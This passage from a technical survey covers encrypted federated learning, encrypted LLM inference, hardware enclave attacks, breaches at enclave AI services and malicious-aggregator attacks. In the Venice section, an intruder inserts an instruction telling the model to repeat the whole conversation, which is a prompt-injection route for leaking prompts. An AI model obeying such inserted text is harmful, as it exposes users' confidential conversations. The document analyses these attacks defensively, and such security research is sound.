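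The evidence that selective encryption protects privacy is weaker than the evidence that it is fast. Li and colleagues tested it against an attack that tries to infer which labels a participant's data contains and how many examples of each. Encrypting as little as 3.1% of the parameters on MNIST, or 5.7% on another image collection, made the attack much worse at counting examples. However, an attack that reconstructs pictures may need only a few first-layer neurons. If a neuron responded to only one picture and its weight gradients are sent in plaintext, they reveal that picture except for its brightness, even if the bias is encrypted. No proof shows that selective encryption prevents this, so it seems unsuitable for medical images unless someone has tested it against such attacks on the actual model.

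### Splitting the key among the participants

A threshold scheme needs neither a common key nor a key server. Each of n participants picks its own secret s_i, and the secret key is their sum,

s = s₁ + … + s_n.

Everyone knows a random polynomial a. Participant i publishes b_i = −a s_i + e_i, where e_i is a small error that hides s_i. Anyone can add up these values to get

b = b₁ + … + b_n = −a s + e, with e = e₁ + … + e_n.

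The pair (b, a) is the collective public key. To encrypt a message m, a participant picks a small random polynomial u and small errors e′ and e″, and computes

c₀ = b u + e′ + Δm and c₁ = a u + e″.

The aggregator adds up such ciphertexts as before, and the total has the same form. To decrypt it, each participant sends the share

h_i = s_i c₁ + f_i,

where f_i is fresh noise. Adding all the shares to c₀ gives

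c₀ + h₁ + … + h_n = (−a s u + e u + e′ + Δm) + (a s u + s e″) + f
= Δm + (e u + e′ + s e″) + f,

where f is the sum of the f_i. The large terms a s u cancel, and dividing by Δ gives m with a small error. No one ever assembles s, because participant i only ever sends b_i and h_i, and the noise in each hides s_i. Without f_i, anyone could divide h_i by c₁ and obtain s_i.

In this version, every participant must help to decrypt. Shamir's scheme can reduce this to any t participants, with the same trade-off between dropouts and colluders as in secure aggregation.

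The fresh noise must be far larger than the ciphertext's own noise. Otherwise the decrypted result would contain traces of the ciphertext's noise, from which an attacker might recover the key. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues follow guidance that sets the fresh noise's typical size at 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) times that of the ciphertext's noise. The modulus q has to be larger to accommodate it, which makes the ciphertexts larger too.

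### A model that nobody decrypts

*HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026) uses threshold CKKS to keep even the finished model encrypted. Its example is a group of organisations that want to train jointly but are not allowed to share a model built on confidential records. Each organisation starts from the same public model, adapts it to its own data and trains a classifier head, the final layer that turns the model's features into a score for each class. It then uploads the encrypted change to its head, weighted by how many examples it has of each class. The server adds up the changes and divides the sum by the encrypted class totals. There are no further rounds of training, and nobody decrypts the resulting head.

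To classify a document, a participant computes the document's features in plaintext, encrypts them and sends them to the server. The server applies the encrypted head and finds the highest score without decrypting anything. The participants then jointly convert the encrypted answer so that only the participant who asked can read it. That participant receives only the label, not the scores, because the scores would let it reconstruct the head after one more query than there are features.

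On four text tasks and one image task, the joint model was 61% to 79% accurate, while models that participants trained alone were 20% to 48% accurate. The joint model kept 85% to 96% of the accuracy of one released in plaintext. A query took 7 to 29 minutes on one processor core, or 56 to 255 seconds with a GPU doing part of the computation. These times might be acceptable for a few difficult fraud cases a day, but not for screening every payment.

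Labels still reveal some information. Kanpak and colleagues estimate that making a copy that agrees with the head 90% of the time takes three to five queries per parameter. With four classes and 768 features, that would be roughly 9,000 to 15,000 queries, or 6 to 10 days at the fastest speed. The system therefore limits how many queries each participant may send.

The server must also be honest. A malicious one could submit part of the encrypted head for decryption instead of an answer, and the participants could not tell the difference, because ciphertexts look alike to anyone who can't decrypt them. For a task with four classes, one such request could expose the entire head. Kanpak and colleagues prove that this problem affects every protocol in which participants decrypt whatever the server presents. A checker could catch the server by repeating its computation, but this would double the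 work.

The reported speeds also somewhat overstate performance, because the implementation adds noise only eight times as large as that of a fresh ciphertext, far less than the security proof requires. Kanpak and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not cover the configuration they measured, and that meeting the noise requirement would change every performance figure. In their tests, every participant also had to help with each answer, so one offline server would have stopped the service.

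### A different key for each participant

Morona-Mínguez and colleagues found a way to avoid the enormous noise when participants need only a sum or an average. Each participant encrypts its update m_i with its own key. During setup, the participants also agree on random values r_i that add up to zero. Participant i sends

b_i = −a (s_i + r_i) + e_i + Δm_i.

When the aggregator adds these up, the r_i cancel. Each participant then sends the decryption share

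h_i = a s_i − e_i + f_i.

Participant i created the error e_i, so it can subtract that error exactly. All the b_i and h_i add up to Δ(m₁ + … + m_n) plus the sum of the f_i. None of the original noise remains, so the f_i can be as small as ordinary encryption errors. Participants using a collective public key can't do this, because nobody knows the total error in that key.

The r_i are as important here as the masks are in secure aggregation. If an aggregator adds b_i to h_i, the term −a r_i remains and hides participant i's update. Without that term, the sum would be Δm_i + f_i, which is the update with a little noise.

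The comparison with a threshold scheme used 32 participants, updates of about 16 million numbers, and a single processor thread. The chosen parameters determine the bits per number.

| Scheme | Bits sent per number | One participant encrypts | Aggregator adds up | One participant's part in decryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own keys, BFV | 42 | 2.6 s | 1.4 s | 2.1 s |
| Own keys, CKKS | 42 | 2.5 s | 1.4 s | 2.3 s |
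| Threshold key, BFV | 240 | 6.5 s | 2.4 s | 28.8 s |
| Threshold key, CKKS | 240 | 12.6 s | 3.1 s | 37.3 s |

An encrypted update would therefore take about 86 MB with separate keys and 492 MB with a threshold key, compared with 66 MB for plain 32-bit numbers. Separate keys save space partly because everyone already knows *a*, so no one has to send it.

This looks like the best of the four arrangements for a handful of hospitals that want only an average. It protects an update even if the aggregator colludes with all but two participants. But the security proof assumes that everyone follows the protocol. The scheme also can't multiply ciphertexts, so it couldn't run HE-OFT's encrypted classifier. Every participant has to finish the round, because a missing r_i leaves a mask in the total. If one drops out, the others can repeat the setup without it. The setup took 14 milliseconds per participant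 in the test with 32 participants and less than a second with 512.

### Sending an encrypted prompt

Key custody is simpler when a single user sends a prompt, because the user's device can keep the only secret key. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The device splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector and encrypts the vectors. It also sends evaluation keys, which let the server compute on ciphertexts but not decrypt them. The server runs the model and returns an encrypted result.

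The operator's staff can't read the prompt or the answer, a court can't make the operator decrypt them, and the user doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. The server still learns the prompt's length. Fan and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol, and their system gives users no way to check that it ran the promised model.

Multiplication makes this far harder than adding updates. The product of two encrypted numbers has the scale Δ², so the server must divide by Δ, which uses up part of the modulus q. After a limited number of multiplications, the server must refresh the ciphertext, which is called bootstrapping. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured one bootstrapping at 18.8 milliseconds on an H100 GPU, and a language model needs a great many.

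The server can't directly compute divisions or exponentials either. It replaces them with polynomials that are accurate only within a fixed range, and a wider range generally needs a polynomial of higher degree, which takes longer to compute. Language models occasionally produce values much larger than the rest, which would require a wider range for all of them. Fan and colleagues reduce these large values by transforming the weights in advance and placing a fixed, public token before the prompt. They also leave a safety margin, because future prompts could still produce values beyond those seen in testing.

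With these methods, Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3 8B on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens in 366 seconds on one H100. An adapted version of THOR, an earlier system, took 1,652 seconds on the same hardware. A faster result, reported by You and colleagues in November 2026, took 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, which is only 3.7 times as fast.

These times cover only the processing of the prompt. The model must then generate its answer one token at a time. In *MOAI* (2026), two of the matrix multiplications in each layer took 12.2 seconds of GPU time for a single token. At that rate, these two operations alone would take six and a half minutes per token across the model's 32 layers. Finding the most likely next token among 128,256 encrypted scores took another 2.5 seconds. *Cachemir* is designed to speed up generation by keeping encrypted intermediate results, as ordinary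 chat services do with unencrypted ones.

For comparison, an H100 can read the roughly 16 GB of weights in an unencrypted Llama-3 8B from its memory in about 5 milliseconds. At full speed, the chip can do the arithmetic for 128 tokens in less time than that. Even if ordinary unencrypted serving took 20 milliseconds, the 94.5 seconds reported by You and colleagues would be more than 4,700 times as long. Llama-3 8B is also a small model, and 128 tokens are only about a hundred words.

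The other cryptographic approach is multi-party computation, in which the user and the server, or several servers, each hold a random-looking part of the data and compute on it together. Fan and colleagues note that these systems support relatively large models but need many rounds of communication and send a lot of intermediate data. The systems' security also depends on the parties not colluding. PUMA, an older system cited in *FESC* (2026), took five minutes to run the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

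Encrypted inference is improving quickly, and a patient might accept a two-minute wait for a small model to classify a confidential note. It is still thousands of times too slow for conversation with a large model. Hardware enclaves slowed text generation by less than 4% in OpenPcc's tests, so anyone who needs a large model to answer private questions today has to rely on the hardware to keep the data confidential.

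## How verified hardware has failed to keep secrets

An enclave keeps a key from the machine's owner only if the memory encryption holds, the attestation is true and the software inside has no serious flaw. Since October 2025, researchers have defeated the memory encryption of current Intel and AMD processors and forged their attestations. In November 2026, intruders gained access to customers' prompts at two companies that sell enclave services without attacking a chip.

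### Why old data still decrypts

A server's memory modules plug into slots near the processor. Anyone who can open the server can fit a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot, and all data going to or from that module then passes through the board. Memory encryption should make this useless, because the board carries only ciphertext. But enclaves on servers use a form of encryption that leaves something out. When the processor writes data m to address A, it stores

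c = E_k(A, m),

where E is a cipher and k is the memory key. The result depends only on the key, the address and the data. If a program writes the same value to the same address twice, the ciphertext is the same both times, so an observer can recognise the value without decrypting it. An old ciphertext also decrypts correctly if it is still at its address, or back there. Suppose a program overwrites "access allowed" with "access denied". If an attacker can keep the old ciphertext in place, the processor will later read "access allowed" and find nothing wrong. Engineers say that such memory lacks freshness.

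A counter n that goes up with every write would solve both problems. The processor would store E_k(A, n, m), so repeated values would look different and an old ciphertext would not match the current count. But a server with 1,024 GiB of memory has about 17 billion blocks of 64 bytes, and that many counters would not fit on a chip. The processor would have to keep them in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old data. To prevent this, it would protect the counters with a tree of integrity tags whose top stays inside the chip. If each tag covered eight entries, the tree would have 12 levels, and a single read might require fetching tags from several of them.

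Intel's original SGX had replay protection, but only for a small area of memory, such as 96 MB. *SecDDR* (2022), a proposal for cheaper memory protection, explains that the integrity tree used to prevent replay requires extra memory accesses, which slow programs down. When chip makers extended encryption to the whole memory, they left replay protection out or limited it to a small part. A large language model doesn't fit in 96 MB, so the enclaves that run one on a server lack replay protection.

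### Four attacks with a circuit board

Researchers have published four attacks of this kind since autumn 2025. WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic, while Battering RAM and DDRop interfere with it.

| Attack | Type of memory | What the board does | What the researchers achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | DDR4 | Records ciphertext | Read guessable data in Intel SGX |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Records ciphertext | Extracted attestation keys and forged attestations |
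| Battering RAM | DDR4 | Redirects addresses | Read SGX data, and made AMD hardware vouch for a backdoored machine |
| DDRop | DDR5 | Discards writes | Read a victim's memory and forged a measurement on Intel TDX |

The listening attacks exploit the repeated ciphertexts. According to Intel (2025), WireTap built a dictionary matching ciphertexts to plaintexts, which works when the data can take only a few values. If a hidden value is always 0 or 1, an observer who has seen the ciphertext of each can read the value from then on. Programs that sign documents handle their secret key in small pieces, and an observer who recognises enough pieces can work out the key.

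In *TEE.fail*, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix extended this attack to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, according to the security news site The Hacker News (2025), whereas earlier work had estimated around $170,000 for such a set-up. They extracted keys from Intel TDX and from AMD SEV-SNP, even with AMD's ciphertext hiding enabled. That feature stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, but it has no effect on a board attached to the memory wires.

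*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, shows what an attacker can do with attestation keys. The TEE.fail team signed a TDX attestation with nonsensical measurements, which described software that could not exist, and it passed verification at Intel's highest trust level, "UpToDate".

On 22 October 2025, the electronic test equipment maker Keysight (2025) wrote that WireTap and Battering RAM did not directly apply to DDR5 or TDX. TEE.fail, published six days later, showed that newer hardware was also vulnerable.

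Battering RAM exploits the lack of freshness checks, using a board that KU Leuven says cost less than 50 euros. The board behaves normally while the server starts up and checks its memory, then later redirects some addresses to places the attacker controls. The researchers could then capture ciphertext from a trusted enclave and replay it into their own enclave, which decrypted it. On AMD hardware, they recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a backdoored one was starting. According to Keysight, AMD's secure processor then attested that the backdoored machine was genuine.

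DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which makes this redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler way to keep old data in place, using a board that makes a memory module discard a write and prevents the processor from detecting it. The parts cost $159, not counting labour or research. The board runs at full speed, which makes it harder to notice than earlier DDR5 boards, which had to slow the memory down to suit second-hand laboratory equipment.

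On Intel TDX, a dropped write can give an attacker's virtual machine access to the server's entire memory. Each protected virtual machine has a table that determines which parts of memory it can reach, and trusted firmware blanks every new page of that table before use. If the board drops the blanking writes, the page keeps whatever the attacker left there, and the processor treats it as a valid table. The attacker's virtual machine can then reach any memory address, including the records that TDX keeps about other virtual machines.

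De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access to corrupt the record that controls whether the host may debug a victim's machine. The corrupted data decrypts to random bits under the victim's key, so each attempt has a 50% chance of switching debugging on, and five attempts have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The host can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original record, leaving no trace in the attestation. On a machine they controlled, they also replaced the launch measurement with that of a trusted program.

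The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read the victim's memory and switched on debugging only in TDX's default mode, logical integrity. The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, detects when data written under one machine's key is read under another's, so it protects the victim's records from the attacker's machine. It doesn't stop the forged measurement, because the attacker's machine and its own record use the same key. A customer who insists on the optional mode therefore gets much better protection for a running machine but no more assurance that it is running the right software.

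### What a forged attestation unlocks

Attested key release fails completely if the attestation is false. Suppose an attacker has extracted the signing key of one processor and wants a developer's weights. They ask the key management service for a challenge, write an attestation that lists the approved measurement, the challenge and their own public key, and sign it with the stolen key. The signature is valid, the certificates lead back to the manufacturer, the challenge is fresh and the measurement is on the policy's list. The service encrypts the data key with the attacker's public key and logs an ordinary request.

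The host usually stores the encrypted checkpoint, because the design is meant to withhold only the key. A dishonest host that obtains the key can decrypt the weights on a machine with no enclave.

An attacker with a DDRop board can get the same key without stealing a signing key. They start a virtual machine whose program copies out any secret it receives, overwrite the machine's measurement with the approved loader's, and let the processor sign it. This is harder to remedy than a stolen signing key, whose certificate the manufacturer can revoke once it learns of the theft. Because no signing key has leaked here, the manufacturer would have to stop trusting a processor that is working as designed.

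Checking the GPU's attestation as well doesn't solve the problem of forged processor attestations. The GPU's attestation covers only the GPU, so an attacker might combine a forged processor attestation with a genuine one from a GPU elsewhere, unless the key service can tell whether the two belong together. SecurityWeek reports that attackers can use keys extracted by TEE.fail to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing.

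One compromised machine can also endanger users of uncompromised ones. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with the encryption used by websites. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), the researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection. None stopped an attack in which a client verifies a legitimate server but encrypts its data to a compromised one. Attestation identifies the software and the type of chip, but it doesn't tell the client which building the chip is in. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, the enclave service behind WhatsApp's AI features.

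### The chip makers' reply

Chip makers say they never promised protection against physical attacks. AMD responded to TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), writing that it plans no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". According to the Ethereum forum post, Intel takes the same position on interposers, and an update to the processor's microcode couldn't fix the memory encryption.

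There is a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks, since large cloud companies guard their data centres and an inspector can find a board placed in a server. The security writer Bruce Schneier notes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that TEE.fail also requires the attacker to compromise the operating system's kernel. That requirement rules out someone with only physical access, such as a cleaner, but not the cloud host, which already controls that software and is the party that enclaves are supposed to keep out.

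De Meulemeester and colleagues make much the same objection, since confidential computing is sold as protection even from the cloud provider. Their attack needs brief physical access once, to install the board, and then runs in software. A technician with access to the racks could install it, someone could tamper with the modules during delivery, or the authorities could compel access to the machine. Some customers chose enclaves because a court can order an ordinary operator to decrypt their data, so compelled access matters to them.

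The strength of the chip makers' reply depends on who has the server. A hospital that rents from a large cloud company can reasonably think a physical attack unlikely, especially if different staff look after the hardware and the hypervisor. A model developer whose weights run on a customer's premises faces a much greater risk, because the customer might steal them and can spend a weekend with the server open. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest addresses this case. Current enclaves are a deterrent there, but they should not be the only barrier protecting valuable weights.

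Developers who place models on other people's machines sometimes protect only part of the computation in an enclave, because running all of it there would be slower. Partial protection adds new weaknesses. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) studies designs that use noise prepared in advance to hide the data passing in and out of the enclave. Reusing this noise is a form of key reuse and carries the same danger as reusing masks in secure aggregation.

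The complete remedy would restore freshness. The 2022 *SecDDR* proposal is designed to avoid the overhead of an integrity tree by securing the connection between the processor and the memory module, so that the processor can detect interference on the wires. This requires new hardware, so it would not protect servers already in use.

Until then, a key service can limit the damage by releasing keys only to individual processors that its owner has registered, in buildings the owner trusts. Phala (2025), an enclave provider, similarly concluded from TEE.fail that attestation alone doesn't prove where a workload runs. Registration would stop an attacker who has broken a processor bought second-hand, but the customer would still have to trust the staff of the registered data centres, though that is far fewer people.

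### Attacks that need no visit

Two attacks published in November 2026 assume only that the host is dishonest. SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand a dishonest host, so AMD could not give the same answer to these attacks.

*Mior* (2026), by a team at ETH Zurich, describes an attack on a server as it starts. During startup, a security processor on the chip sets up a table of ownership and access rights for the whole memory. The researchers changed the chip's internal routing so that these entries went to a graphics card under their control instead of the main memory. When the security processor apparently checked its work, the card returned the expected values, and the server started without errors even though part of its protection was missing.

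The host could then turn on debugging for a confidential virtual machine and read or change its memory. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, the team gave a malicious machine the measurement of a harmless one, so a key service would have accepted it. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the computer, and needs a suitable device such as a graphics card, of which an AI server has several.

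The researchers tested Mior on one recent processor. They think two earlier generations may also be affected, but they could not change the BIOS on those machines.

Skyfall, from ETH Zurich and Google, reads secrets that the processor leaves behind in its cache. When a host makes a virtual machine fail to start, the chip has already loaded part of the machine's saved state and doesn't clean it up as it usually would. The researchers recovered a disk encryption key this way after changing the test machine's software to pause when the key was within reach. They say a real attacker could step through the program to the same point.

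AMD treated both Mior and Skyfall as faults to repair. It issued firmware for Mior and microcode for Skyfall in August, and planned to send server makers the remaining updates in November and December 2026. The customer depends on the host to install these updates. A strict client can refuse a machine with out-of-date firmware, but a machine that hasn't been repaired against Mior may give false attestations. Mior was at least the third published attack on the same ownership table in little more than a year, after RMPocalypse and Fabricked. The team says it is a separate flaw from Fabricked.

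### Intact enclaves, exposed prompts

No public evidence connects the known thefts from enclave services with any of these hardware attacks. The intruders exploited ordinary software weaknesses, which costs less than a hardware attack and can be done remotely.

Phala had two incidents in 2026. In June, an attacker exploited the interface customers use to manage their virtual machines, which did not properly check who was allowed to change a machine. The attacker replaced the script that runs before a customer's program starts. Saving the change restarted the machine, so the new script ran at once, and Phala reported that it copied the customer's secrets to the attacker's server. The secrets had been encrypted in storage, but Phala's *Security incident notice* (2026) says the script may have read them after the machine started and decrypted them.

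Only machines that used Phala's ordinary key service were affected. Machines whose key service relied on a blockchain were not, presumably because the management interface alone could not change the public record of which software may receive a key. If so, who controlled the key-release policy mattered more than the enclave did.

In the simpler November incident, a Phala server that handled prompts was running in a developer bypass mode, so it lacked the protection customers were paying for. According to Miller, the attacker also had to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through its monitoring dashboard. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had earlier reported similar cases in which Phala's live traffic passed through software left in a bypass mode. The marketplace OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, which was most of Phala's traffic. It sent none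 after 11 November, once a study that planted fake secrets in prompts had exposed several providers.

At NEAR AI, the enclave was switched on and worked as designed. The company ran models inside it with SGLang, a popular open-source program. SGLang has an administrative function for loading new weights that can execute the data it receives as code. Operators are supposed to protect this function with a password, but NEAR AI never set one. Only a proxy, a program that filters incoming requests, protected the function from the internet, and the proxy was also flawed. Between 6 and 8 November, an attacker sent a request through the proxy and ran malicious code inside the enclave, where the plaintext was.

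NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the attacker could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, including those sent in confidential mode. From there the attacker reached other systems and downloaded the account details of about 100 users and the chat history and settings of 18 AI agents that ran outside any enclave. The company says it found no sign that the attacker opened stored conversations or uploaded files from its chat service.

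The browser maker Brave uses NEAR AI's enclaves for some chats with its assistant, Leo. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) notes that NEAR AI has not disclosed whether the breached server handled any of those chats, or whether the company contacted the people whose requests passed through it.

The company teemoon, an outside reviewer, noticed part of the danger before the theft. It had reviewed every software image that NEAR AI had published since July. In August it recorded that the administrative functions had no password, and in September that only the proxy protected them. It missed that one of the functions could run code and that the proxy could let an outside request through. Because the code was public, reviewers had a real chance to prevent the theft, but the attacker had access to the same information.

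### A reply key outside the encryption

Venice sells access to models that run in other companies' enclaves. It promises in its documentation that the user's device encrypts each prompt and that only those enclaves can decrypt it. The device also sends a public key for encrypting the reply. In the format Venice uses, this key is in an unencrypted header next to the encrypted prompt, and Venice's server rewrites that header on every request.

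An intruder who controlled that server could replace the user's key with their own. The enclave would then decrypt the prompt, compute the answer and encrypt it for the intruder, who could read it, re-encrypt it with the user's real key and pass it on. KTibow, the researcher who reported the flaw, pointed out that an intruder could also insert an instruction telling the model to repeat the whole conversation, so that the answer would include the user's prompts.

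A small design change prevents the substitution. If the device puts the reply key inside the encrypted message, or if both sides derive one session key for the prompt and answer, as in OpenPcc, a server in the middle can't swap the key without breaking the exchange. Attestation doesn't reveal the mistake, because the enclave runs exactly the published code, which accepts the header without verifying it.

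Volunteers had reviewed this code four times since March without noticing the problem. Miller did one of the reviews, and Juraj Bednar, who wrote a program for using Venice's encryption, did two. Bednar did find other weaknesses, which he describes in *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*. The machine that decrypts the prompts ran a development version of its system software. It also assembled its program at start-up from a stored cache, so the measurement didn't establish exactly which code would run.

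Auditors found a similar problem with unmeasured inputs in Meta's enclave service for WhatsApp. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them severe enough that an attacker could have bypassed the system's privacy guarantees. Meta fixed them. The auditors' main lesson is never to trust data that the measurement doesn't cover, because the host can change how an approved program behaves by supplying the settings it reads after starting.

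Smaller providers rarely get this kind of scrutiny. Miller knows of only one professional audit, from 2025, of the software stack that Phala, NEAR AI and Venice depend on, and of no private inference provider that pays outsiders to report flaws in that stack.

### Checking behaviour as well as code

*Attested Code, Unattested Behavior*, an audit of six enclave-based AI services by computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues, identified nine classes of failure that recurred among them. *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference* (Kang, 2026) gives examples. Verification could succeed when the service ran a different model from the one the user had approved, when nobody had checked the settings that control how the model generates text, or when there was no evidence that the attested processor and GPU had worked on the same request.

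A customer could therefore verify everything the service offered and still get answers from a cheaper model. An approved program might also return the right answer while writing the prompt to a log that the host can read. Auditors can catch such faults, but they can't follow every path through a large program, as the reviews of NEAR AI and Venice showed.

Kang's group proposes to replace part of that reading with mathematical proof. In formal verification, researchers describe a program's possible behaviour in logic and prove that every execution has a given property, instead of testing a sample of executions. The group's project, Confine, published in December 2026, has produced two systems.

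The group designed Verity, an inference service, to be verified. The proof shows that a successful response depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that it returns through the encrypted channel of the client who asked. This rules out one kind of leak between customers, in which a service reuses the memory for a model's intermediate results and Alice's medical question influences Bob's answer. That can happen even if the program never reads an invalid address. The proof should also rule out a fault like Venice's, where the answer could go to someone else's key.

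Bastion, developed with Intrinsic Technologies, starts from llama2.c, an existing small program for running language models. It proves that the compiled program can't create, change or delete files and can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the layout of Llama-2-7B, so a developer can retrain the model without redoing the proof. The guarantee is narrower than Verity's because it limits where the output can go but doesn't establish that the answer is correct.

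Both systems are much smaller than those customers use. Verity runs Qwen3-0.6B, which has about 600 million parameters, roughly an 800th of a model with 500 billion. Bastion's model has 7 billion parameters and dates from 2023. Commercial services run programs like SGLang, which change often, depend on many other packages and spread the work over several GPUs. Proving the same properties for such a program would take far more work, and an operator would have to repeat some of it after each update.

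A small verified component could still be useful much sooner. The part of a service that receives a prompt, passes it to the model and returns the answer is much simpler than the model server, and NEAR AI's proxy and Venice's reply header both belong to that part. But the proofs assume that the processor isolates the program and reports its measurement correctly, so a host with a DDRop board could run an unverified program and present it as a verified one.

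## Malicious aggregators and colluding participants

Secure aggregation and homomorphic encryption hide each participant's update from an aggregator that follows the protocol, without requiring participants to trust a chip. But in most systems the aggregator also delivers the participants' public keys, decides who takes part and sends out the model. A malicious aggregator can use any of these roles to isolate one participant's update without breaking the encryption.

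### False keys

In the masking protocol, participants exchange public keys through the aggregator. If the aggregator sends participant 1 two of its own public keys, labelled as those of participants 2 and 3, participant 1 unknowingly agrees on its pairwise masks with the aggregator. Participant 1 also uses the false keys to encrypt the shares of its self-mask seed, so the aggregator can read those shares and rebuild the seed. If the update is 5, the self-mask 11 and the pairwise masks 58 and 23, participant 1 sends 97. The aggregator subtracts the three masks, which total 92, and recovers the update.

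Participant 1 can't detect this from the messages it receives. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues, 2019) concludes that private channels between participants require either an aggregator that behaves honestly at least while it distributes keys, or another party or public bulletin board that participants trust not to collude with the aggregator.

*Lotto* (2024), a protocol for selecting participants, uses such a board. Each participant registers its own public key there, over a connection that doesn't pass through the aggregator. However, the authority behind the board also generates the key pairs that participants use in the protocol, and sends each participant its encrypted private key. Participants therefore have to trust the authority not to keep copies of the private keys.

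*Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) requires the aggregator to commit to a single list of keys. The aggregator arranges the keys' fingerprints in a Merkle tree, where each higher fingerprint is computed from those below it, ending in a single fingerprint at the top. Changing any key would change the top fingerprint. Each participant receives its neighbours' keys with short proofs that they belong to the tree, and stops if a proof fails.

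If all participants have the same root hash for the Merkle tree, the aggregator can't show them different lists of keys. A hospital that checks its own entry would also discover a false key under its name. But the tree doesn't show whether the other names belong to real hospitals.

### Invented participants

An aggregator that can invent participants can isolate one real participant's update without replacing anyone's key. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues describe this attack in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (2023). The aggregator selects one real phone and fills the rest of the round with devices it controls, which send updates of zero. The masks still cancel, so the sum is the real phone's update. The aggregator does this only in occasional rounds, so it still trains a useful model and attracts less attention.

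Google researchers showed that adding devices is feasible by putting 189 of their own into Gboard's training alongside real users for a research project. Boenisch and colleagues also consider an attack by a few employees plausible, because a change to a company's code often needs approval from only two or three people.

Certificates can prevent this attack if the authority that issues them verifies who each applicant is. Six hospitals that know one another can each check the other five, but a phone owner can't check thousands of strangers. Certificates also give little protection if the company that runs the aggregator can obtain as many as it likes.

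Random selection makes it harder for an aggregator to surround a victim with fake participants. In Aion, a protocol by Liu and colleagues, each participant uses its own secret to compute a random number that decides whether it joins a round. It also proves that it computed the number correctly, so the aggregator can't choose the group. If a tenth of the registered devices are fake and a round has 100 participants, the chance that the victim's 99 companions are all fake is 1 in 10⁹⁹. The protection disappears if the aggregator can register enough fake devices to outnumber the real ones many times over.

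*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) goes further and concludes that secure aggregation is unnecessary, because participants must trust either the server, which would make federated learning unnecessary, or a third party that checks the server. That conclusion is too strong, because an authority can vouch for hospitals' keys without receiving any of their data. Masks also protect updates from a thief who copies the aggregator's files and from an employee who can read them but can't change the protocol.

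### A different model for the victim

*Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) describes an attack that needs no false keys or accomplices. The aggregator sends the victim the normal model and everyone else a doctored one that produces an update of zero.

The attack exploits neurons that compute *z* = **w**·**x** + *b* and output *z* if it is positive and zero otherwise. If the aggregator sets **w** to zero and *b* to −1, *z* is −1 for any data, so the neuron's output and gradient are both zero. In simple networks, doing this to the first layer and keeping the later biases at zero or below suppresses almost the entire gradient. The sum then contains only the victim's gradient, regardless of the number of participants.

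The attack also works with federated averaging, even when participants send back their trained weights. The other *n* − 1 participants return the doctored weights θ′ unchanged, so the aggregator receives

(*n* − 1)θ′ + θ_victim.

It chose θ′ itself, so it can subtract the first term.

The other participants could notice that their updates are zero and refuse to continue, leaving too few to unmask the sum. Pasquini and colleagues therefore devised a less detectable version that suppresses only two parameters, about 0.0007% of the model they tested. The aggregator trains the victim's copy so that these two parameters have a non-zero gradient only if a particular picture is in the victim's batch. Everyone else's gradient for them is zero, so the sum reveals whether the victim used that picture.

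In tests on three image collections, this method always detected the target picture when it was present. It was about 99% accurate for batches of up to 128 pictures, and similar pictures caused most of the false alarms. The aggregator must already have the target picture, but it could use a patient's picture to find out whether a hospital had treated that patient.

Pasquini and colleagues also propose an inexpensive defence. Each pair of participants computes its mask from both its shared seed and the model it received:

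mask = F(s_{u,v}, θ),

where F is a pseudorandom function. Suppose participants 1 and 2 would derive the mask 37 from the normal model and 81 from the doctored one. If they received different models, participant 1 adds 37 and participant 2 subtracts 81. This leaves −44 in the total, and the aggregator can't calculate that number without their seed. The defence requires no extra messages. Participants could instead exchange signed fingerprints of their models, but this may add a round of communication. Both methods need trustworthy public keys.

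Some later protocols check the model in other ways. In Aion, the aggregators vote on it, so one malicious aggregator can't send different versions to different participants. *RLSA-PFL* (Sultan, Bo and colleagues, 2025) uses authentication codes that pass through intermediate servers, and its check works if at least one of those servers and two participants are honest.

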